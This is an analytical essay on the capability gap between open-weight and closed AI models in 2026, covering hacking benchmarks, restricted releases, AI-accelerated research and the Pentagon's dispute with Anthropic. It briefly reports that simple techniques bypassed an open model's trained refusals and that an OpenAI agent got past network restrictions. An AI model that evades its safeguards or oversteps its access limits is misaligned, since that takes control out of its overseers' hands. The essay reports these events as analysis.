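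That interval probably understates the lag, because a model that finished the attack only 3 percent of the time would still have about a one-in-four chance of finishing it at least once in ten attempts. The average number of steps is a steadier measure. K3 averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so K3 was about five months behind on that measure.

Reliability matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes seven independent attempts has slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. In the simulation, a failed attempt only uses up computing power, because there are no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-guarded network, each failure could give the attacker away, so the closed models' higher success rate would matter more.

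As in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the institutes ran the closed models without the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers face. When SaferAI, a non-profit group, tried to run a hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7, the model refused so consistently that the group couldn't finish, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the joint tests, K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Someone without special access may therefore have to choose between K3's 32 percent and a closed model that refuses the task.

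### Five months on exploits

AISI had warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to doing so within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing.

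Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the Chrome flaws and got a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3's weights were released about 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to present open models as dangerous, but Irregular, a company that tests models' attack skills, also found a jump in open models' abilities. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multistage scenarios. The model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for any open model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released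 in December 2025, which suggests that open models lag closed ones by around eight months.

Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That puts it level with the best closed models of March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview, if the gap is counted back from the estimate's publication in mid-October, or with those of January or February if it is counted back from the release of the weights. Either way, Epoch's figure is consistent with the upper part of AISI's range.

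Tests on public software may overstate the abilities of both open-weight and closed models. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code it had memorised in training. This would help an attacker less with software the model had not seen. Irregular saw closed models use memorised code too, so the measured lag between open-weight and closed models may be about right even if the absolute scores are too high.

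A restriction can lose its value quickly. According to Z.ai's description of *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training, during which hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after it released GLM-5.2.

### Who gets a restricted model, and what others can use

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to a group of large launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*. It promised them $100 million in free credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Even after Anthropic extended the programme, the great majority of companies and independent security researchers had no access.

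OpenAI followed within about a week with GPT-5.4-Cyber, also released only in part, according to Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). By July its newer GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. OpenAI limited the model's strongest security features to approved users of its Daybreak programme. A rival closed developer caught up before any open model did, and Anthropic's restriction remained useful partly because OpenAI imposed a similar one.

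OpenAI used the same approach in September for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety rules. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. Other customers got a version that refuses advanced security requests, though OpenAI said it planned to widen access through Daybreak.

In July, open models gave people without access to restricted closed models some help with finding software flaws but little with exploiting them. The security company Semgrep tested models on one common flaw, where a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they request. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms, compared with 37 percent for the best Claude model, and cost about 17 cents per flaw found. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told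 SC Media that Mythos's real strength was turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". GLM-5.3 made that statement out of date within two months.

Defenders also need exploits, because a working one proves that a flaw is real and worth fixing first. But a security team that lacked access to Mythos Preview and waited for GLM-5.3 got that model at the same time as every attacker, so it had no head start, which is the main advantage a restricted release gives defenders.

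Z.ai borrowed the method to launch GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company gave the model first to selected partners and said it would open the most sensitive security functions only to verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary arrangement with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai has since published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, so it can now enforce any user verification only on its own service.

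The refusals that Z.ai trained into the weights offer little protection either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post by Anthropic staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

### What defenders did with the time

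Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing with giving defenders a head start, during which the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But finding a flaw protects people only after a programmer writes a fix and each user or administrator installs it.

The weak point became clear in October 2026, which some security experts call "Black October". On 20 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, announced an emergency update for two serious flaws. Experts had known about this type of flaw for decades but thought it too hard to exploit, according to Mother Jones. In August, researchers exploited it using new closed models from Google and OpenAI. A team led by OpenAI wrote fixes, which were released on 21 October. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, complained that the process was slow and manual.

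Attackers moved quickly once the news was out. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026), citing The Guardian, adds that some attempts began about ten hours before the official announcement. Many operators, including governments, took their sites offline until they could install the fix.

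A fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits after Mozilla published the corrected code but before users received the update. This worked for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. When an open model is this capable, any delay between publishing a fix and delivering it gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw, however long ago defenders found it.

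Known flaws are also accumulating faster than people can easily fix them. Large technology companies and open-source projects used to report a couple of dozen critical flaws a month and now typically report 600, according to Mother Jones, citing Epoch AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that he no longer thought "we will be able to fix all the bugs". Both Altman and Brockman sell tools for finding and fixing flaws, so they have some interest in causing alarm. But if they are right, the monthly fixing rate *r* will fall and each month of restriction will prevent less harm.

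Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, doubts that the restriction achieved much. A few weeks before Black October, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and been public for over a month, yet little had visibly changed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by this but admitted to being nervous, and thought that "fine" understated the expensive adjustment ahead.

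His comparison leaves out the nearly five months that defenders had already spent with Mythos Preview when GLM-5.3 appeared. Mozilla alone had reported 423 security fixes in April. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence of what attackers would have done with the same capability in April, when those flaws were still open, and it may even suggest that the restriction worked. Lambert's stronger point is that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since a criminal with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

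### Does wide access favour attackers or defenders?

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike, published an open letter on 24 July 2026, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accepted that nobody can recall published weights, but argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. They wrote that open models would let many teams find and fix flaws, whereas relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

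Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a company statement. He denied ever wanting a ban on open models and agreed with much of the letter, but disputed its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely" and wanted mandatory tests before release to settle such questions. Each side's position also suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

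The Next Web reports a similar disagreement between Hugging Face's Clem Delangue and SaferAI's Henry Papadatos. Delangue said that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different targets. A browser company can protect millions of people by fixing a flaw once and updating their browsers automatically, but a hospital may run old equipment that it can't update without interrupting care.

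The letter's argument depends on what attackers can already do. Suppose a wide release would let them do 100 units of harm in the first month and let defenders fix 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month. Total harm would be 500. Under a restricted release, the few approved defenders fix only 5 percent a month until open models catch up after five months, when everyone gets access and the rate rises to 20 percent. If attackers can do nothing in the meantime, total harm falls to 387. But if existing tools already let them do harm at a quarter of the full rate, the first five months add 113, which brings the total back to 500. If their existing tools are better than that, the wide release causes less harm than the restricted one.

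Existing tools may well be that good against poorly defended targets. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-assisted campaigns so far have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched systems. The first release of a new capability is more dangerous for well-maintained software. The letter's argument that defenders need to match attackers is weak while only defenders have the model, but it becomes stronger once an open model has reached the same level.

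### Biology

Amodei's main example against the letter is biology. He worries that capable models could help people turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly and with widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. The formula for software flaws is a loose analogy here, but by that formula, a six-month lead would prevent only about 11 percent of the harm if defenders closed 2 percent of their exposure each month.

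There is much less evidence about what open models can do in biology than in hacking. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both legitimate research and weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in its comparison.

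Both evaluations concern a single model, and they are better evidence of whether it answers than of whether a person could cause harm with the answers. Someone trying to make a weapon would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. "A few months" is also a vaguer estimate than AISI's for hacking, which is based on dozens of graded tasks. The results suggest that a user refused by a closed model could get an answer from an open one. Neither result establishes the marginal risk, which depends on whether the answer would be correct and would add anything to what textbooks already contain.

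### When a restriction prevents harm and when it delays it

In hacking, the evidence suggests that closed models lead open ones by roughly four to seven months. That gives some targets enough time to fix most of their flaws. A browser company that fixes half of its remaining flaws each month would close about 97 percent of them in five months, leaving few for attackers who then downloaded an equally capable open model. An organisation that fixes only 5 percent a month would still have 77 percent of its flaws after five months, so the restriction would mainly delay attacks on it.

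If an open model already gives the same help, a closed developer's refusal delays a competent attacker by at most the time it takes to switch models. The refusal can still stop people who lack the skill or patience to switch, including some who would have done harm. The developer has to weigh that benefit against turning away defenders with the same filter.

Each stronger closed model also starts a new interval before open models catch up. If its developer again gives defenders access first, they can look for kinds of flaw that no open model can yet find. To keep the benefit, they have to finish, and their customers have to install the fixes, before an open model can find the same flaws. A clinic that updates its systems once a year could install them too late.

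## Uses where the leader keeps its advantage, and models kept in-house

A security defender refused by a closed developer eventually gets an open model that can find the flaws a closed model finds today. But when the value of a use lies in being more capable than rivals, reaching the same level later may be worth very little. Suppose a new closed model can identify underpriced shares that earlier models missed. Traders who have it buy those shares until the price corrects. A trader who downloads an equally good open model three months later is too late to profit from them, and by then competitors may have a newer closed model that can identify pricing errors the open one misses.

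The value of a lead depends on how quickly its holder can use it. Suppose a new level of capability brings 100 unsolved research problems within reach, and a group with the closed model solves a fifth of the remaining problems each month. It will have solved 49 after three months and 74 after six, leaving the rest to followers. If each result needs slow laboratory work and the group solves only 2 percent of the remaining problems a month, it will have solved just 11 after six months. With the same lag, a follower could miss most of the new results in mathematics but few of those in drug development.

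Small advantages also add up when a contest has many rounds. Mozilla's figures for professional knowledge work imply that Claude Fable 5 would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons with the open Kimi K3. If victory went to whoever won most of 25 independent rounds at those odds, the side with Fable would win about nine times in ten.

The effect of a refusal also depends on whom else the developer refuses. A refusal puts a firm at a disadvantage if its competitors still have access, but if Anthropic turned down every trading firm, none would fall behind the others. A refusal also hurts a firm that competes with the developer itself. Anyone trying to build a better model than Anthropic's has this disadvantage, because Anthropic's own researchers can use Fable for work that the company restricts for outsiders.

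### Falling costs help leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how followers can keep catching up with old capabilities without ever drawing level. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper because chips improve and because researchers find methods that need less calculation. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test, and in 2021 it cost $5. The paper combines both causes in one formula:

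performance = f_a(f_h(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing power, f_h converts that money into a number of calculations, and f_a converts the calculations into performance. As f_h and f_a improve, more developers can afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But every budget, including the largest, also buys more performance than before, which they call the performance effect.

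This example uses invented numbers to show how the two work together. Suppose a follower spends $100 million on each model and a leader spends $1 billion, efficiency triples every year, and performance rises 10 points each time spending multiplied by efficiency grows tenfold. In the last column, the leader also triples its spending every year.

| Year | Follower | Leader | Leader with rising budget |
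|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 29.1 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 24.3 | 38.6 |

The follower reaches the leader's original 10 points after about two years, but by then the leader has 20. Because the leader's budget keeps rising, its lead grows each year. Pilz and colleagues consider this the realistic case, since the largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others.

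If a task has a performance ceiling, the leader loses its advantage once the follower reaches it too. For a task that gains nothing beyond 15 points, the leader reaches that level in a little over a year and the follower in a little over three, after which the two are equally useful. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. Contests have no practical ceiling, because a competitor can always gain from being slightly better. The paper's examples are algorithmic trading, court cases and entertainment companies competing for the same audience.

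The basic model assumes that everyone uses only what they can train themselves, which makes followers look worse off than they are. A company that downloads Kimi K3 pays nothing for its training, so publishing the weights brings old capabilities within reach much sooner than falling costs alone would. The model also assumes that everyone learns of better training methods at the same time, which makes leaders look worse off than they are. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect private methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs.

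### Models that outsiders can't use at all

A developer can also refuse everyone by not releasing a model. Outsiders then can't buy access to it, bypass its safeguards or train their own models on its answers. They may not know it exists. The developer forgoes all revenue from the model, but its staff can keep using it.

Holding a model back can shrink a developer's lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

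On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice-based cryptography obtained with unreleased Claude models. This kind of cryptography protects data using mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers developed it because large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break much of the encryption in use today. The main paper describes an algorithm that in theory solves some of the problems behind two of the new lattice-based standards. Anthropic said this lowered its long-term confidence in them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*.

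Nobody can use the encryption attack that Anthropic found in practice. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that it would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. According to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, a group of 21 leading cryptographers said the work "falls far short" of breaking encryption standards. The work did surprise one independent reviewer, who found it theoretically interesting.

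The papers are therefore evidence that Anthropic had private models that could help find something specialists had missed. They don't show how far those models were ahead of the best open ones. To measure that gap, someone would have to give an open model the same problem, computing budget and expert help. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) leaves a similar uncertainty. Its researchers used Mythos Preview to find attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. A month later the open GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws in Chrome, but that doesn't mean it could have found the mathematical attacks.

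Anthropic also decided who would learn of the lattice result and when. It shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government before publication. Researchers began to hear of a discovery after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, and rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption that protects online communications. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, said there had been little reason to keep such a harmless result secret for so long. If the result had been a practical attack, the people who saw the drafts would have had time to protect themselves while everyone else went on using vulnerable systems.

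AI companies have also told the US government about discoveries that they haven't made public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American security agencies said in a joint statement on 2 December that several of these discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said that the National Security Agency's warning that day concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's published work. The official didn't say which companies were involved. It isn't clear how serious the weaknesses are, and Anthropic's assurance that its lattice papers have no practical effect doesn't settle that question.

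The Standard, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told the company's own researchers to stop using its models to attack encryption. He reportedly warned that a major breakthrough could "melt the internet".

OpenAI released a much larger body of work, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October. The same model was behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians can confirm such a proof without access to the model, but they still have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

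These manuscripts are broader evidence of a private lead than one set of cryptography papers, but a count of successes doesn't show how often the model failed, how much the work cost or how much people helped. Anyone can now build on the results, including people who use open models, but later researchers can't be the first to prove them. OpenAI could also have kept a commercially valuable method to itself.

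The cryptography announcements prompted Raschka to measure how far behind open models were, but his figures cover only public models, so they leave out any lead from models kept in-house.

### Does a lead compound?

A private model is more valuable to its developer if it speeds up work on the next one. The leader would then have better research tools than its followers, and its lead could grow.

Anthropic's figures suggest that AI is taking over more of this work. The company said in September that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share is a poor measure of speed, because Claude could lead a project that people would have finished just as quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that month that AI had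 been advancing much faster since about the summer. But Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

A later estimate is closer to a doubling. In November METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine internal data and interview staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers thought AI was responsible for much of the increase, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The two findings are compatible if progress sped up during the autumn, or if it sped up more on well-specified tasks than on others.

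Even a doubling might not lead to continuing acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any additional researchers or chips. Better models have to help researchers enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The paper measures the strength of this feedback loop as a product of three terms:

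strength = return to research × extra research effort per point × points gained from efficiency

Progress keeps accelerating if the product of the three terms is greater than 1. The first term is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year. The last is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term must therefore be at least 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

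Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic engineers reported in the spring that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still uncertain. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit, which would make the true figure lower, but they expect it to rise as models improve. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

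A feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still enlarge a lead. At 9 percent per point, the loop's strength is about 0.6. A private improvement of one point would eventually help its owner gain another 0.6 points, then another 0.36, and so on, until the lead levels off at 2.5 points. If the strength rose above 1, the calculated lead would keep growing without limit, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small technical gaps between companies could then become large gaps in power.

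This calculation assumes that followers can't use the improved model, which is true if the developer keeps it in-house. If the developer sells it, rivals and open developers may get some of the same help with their own research, despite contracts that forbid it.

Even then, a model can propose experiments faster than the available chips can run them, and some new training methods work well only in very large training runs. AI may also be much better at improving code that a computer can test than at choosing which research to pursue. Rapid gains in such narrow skills wouldn't necessarily make models much more useful for other work. If leads were already compounding quickly, open models should have fallen further behind in 2026. Their measured lag hasn't clearly increased, although the measurement excludes anything developers have kept private.

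Anthropic plans to slow this feedback loop slightly. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that work on safety and security is exempt and that Anthropic decides what counts as such work. If the company trained a new frontier model every two months, the rule would keep the newest one out of capabilities research about a quarter of the time. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

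### Did open models gain ground during the pauses?

Closed developers held back some of their work in the second half of 2026, which might have given open models a chance to catch up. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In late September, the company paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent bypassed network restrictions. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

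Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights against theft. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the dates. But Anthropic's October filing for a stock-market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

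Open models did appear to narrow the gap. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in July, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. But the 64 days run from 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, so later pauses couldn't have changed the starting date. OpenAI's August pause could have changed it slightly. GPT-6 Astra came out two days after Fable 5.1. If the pause delayed Astra by two weeks, and Astra scores at least as high as K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, the lag would have been 76 days without the pause.

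A pause by closed developers shrinks the level gap before it shortens the measured lag. Suppose the frontier rises by 2 points a month and open models are six months, or 12 points, behind. If closed developers stop for six weeks while open developers continue, the level gap shrinks to 9 points by the end of the pause. The measured lag stays at six months until open models reach the score at which the frontier stopped, about six months after the pause began. It then falls to four and a half months. Any effect of Anthropic's delay will take even longer to appear, because the delayed model would have needed months of training before its release.

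The gap in level doesn't show that the frontier has stopped moving either. Developers can keep releasing models they have already trained while they pause work on the next ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five days after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Fable 5.2 leads K3.1 Pro by 31 points on Raschka's index.

The lag also varies too much between releases for two models to establish a trend. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek's R1 was 130. Together with the two Kimi models, they average 90 days, with a standard deviation of about 30, so a fall of 31 days between two releases is unremarkable. Moonshot may have shortened the lag by finding better training methods, learning from closed models released over the summer, or publishing its weights sooner after training. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December,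 which is no evidence that American open models were catching up.

Shelving a finished model also differs from pausing its training. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it narrowed the gap customers could see but kept what it had learned. The September pause went further because it also stopped OpenAI's staff from using the most capable models with tools.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American developers usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that long, or nearly half of the 93 days that Raschka measured in December. But if OpenAI and Google keep going, Anthropic loses its position by delaying, and the frontier that open developers are trying to catch doesn't slow down.

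In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that it would take many years of slowdown to reduce the risks of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) to a very low level. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes that a long enough slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

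## Governments that are refused, and governments that cut off access

Two disputes in 2026 tested the political version of the claim, that a closed developer's refusal can't change what a government does. In February Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. In June the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models, and governments abroad saw how quickly they could lose access to an American model.

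### Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, and even allowed offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Both limits were in force in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

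That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had never had to consider.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". If Anthropic still refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. A government with that kind of power can try to overcome a developer's refusal even without a substitute model, open or closed.

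Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day and formally signed it on 3 March. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, though the government later conceded that he had no authority to do so, according to Mondaq.

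The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and couldn't change or switch off a model once it was running on the military's systems. In these respects the Pentagon's copy of Claude was like an open-weight model. It would also have become outdated, as an open-weight model does, because each new version of Claude is a separate model that Anthropic has to deliver.

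The Pentagon could therefore have broken the terms without Anthropic noticing, at least until someone leaked the breach. But it fought hard to remove the terms, which suggests that they mattered to officials anyway, perhaps because breaking a contract carries legal risk, or because officials objected in principle to a supplier setting limits.

### Who replaced Claude

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude in classified settings (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude, because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models.

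*Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) reports that by 5 May seven companies had agreements for classified work that allowed "any lawful use". OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supplied closed models, while Amazon and Microsoft provided computing infrastructure. The other two were Nvidia, which publishes the weights of its own models, and Reflection AI, an American startup that planned to do the same but had not yet released a model. Curry doesn't say which supplier took over which task, so it is unclear whether an open model did any of Claude's former work.

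Without Nvidia and Reflection, the Pentagon would still have had three closed developers willing to sell on its terms. As with Cursor, rivals did most to reduce Anthropic's leverage. Open models would have mattered more if those rivals had insisted on the same two limits. Some of their staff wanted something similar. About 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to end the company's deal, and hundreds at OpenAI signed a similar letter. Neither company withdrew, although a 2018 petition by 4,000 Google employees had led Google not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage.

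If all the closed developers had refused, an open model might still have been good enough for surveillance, which requires only a certain level of capability, but not for autonomous weapons, which have to beat an opponent's. The Pentagon would also have had to choose between Chinese open models, which it could hardly put in weapons, and American ones, which were further behind the closed models.

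The new suppliers' terms may have been less permissive than the phrase "any lawful use" suggests. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and later amended its agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei had told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's protections were "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo. Outsiders can't tell from the public descriptions who was right.

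It is also unclear how completely the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Claude was reportedly important in planning for the Iran war, which began just after Trump's order. Curry writes that the Pentagon cancelled the $200 million contract, but the government's lawyers told the California court in the summer that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The six-month phase-out suggests that switching was harder for the military than for Lockheed.

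### The NSA exception

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, may keep using Anthropic's models despite the exclusion. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the *New York Times*, says that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles personally approved the arrangement.

The reported reason was that intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Anthropic's Mythos ran on older chips as well, which supposedly made it the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks.

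Anthropic's leverage over the NSA therefore came largely from how hard it was for the agency to switch to another model. Even an equally good rival model would be of little use to an agency that couldn't run it. This advantage may not last, because the White House approved $9 billion for new AI chips, subject to a vote in Congress. Once the agencies have those chips, OpenAI and Google become real alternatives.

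Older chips can also run open models. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed version of a large Chinese model such as GLM-5. If the report is right that only Mythos met the NSA's needs, open models must have been unsuitable for some reason other than memory. The NSA may have refused to use Chinese models, or found open models too weak at the hacking it wanted Mythos for.

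The contract, which was still being finalised at the time of the report, reportedly left out the phrase "any lawful use" and barred the model from processing Americans' data. If so, the government accepted a version of a limit that it had punished Anthropic for demanding. This may have been a small concession, since the law already restricts how the NSA can target Americans. But the White House reportedly wanted to use the contract as a template for agreements with other companies, which would extend the limit to companies that had never insisted on it.

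Anthropic would still have no technical way to check how the NSA used the model. Enforcing the clause would depend on the agency's own lawyers and overseers, or on an employee who reported a violation.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had excluded it under two laws. The district court in California ruled on 27 August. The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, and ruled on 25 September. The comparison below draws on the California order and the National Law Review's summary of the D.C. Circuit's decision.

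| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest conduct the law covers | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic rejected a contract term |

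In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and denied it a chance to respond. She didn't believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage. One day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated its product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that its reasons didn't matter because the law concerned what a supplier does to a product. This seems to conflict with evidence in the California case that the two disputed limits on military use were purely contractual.

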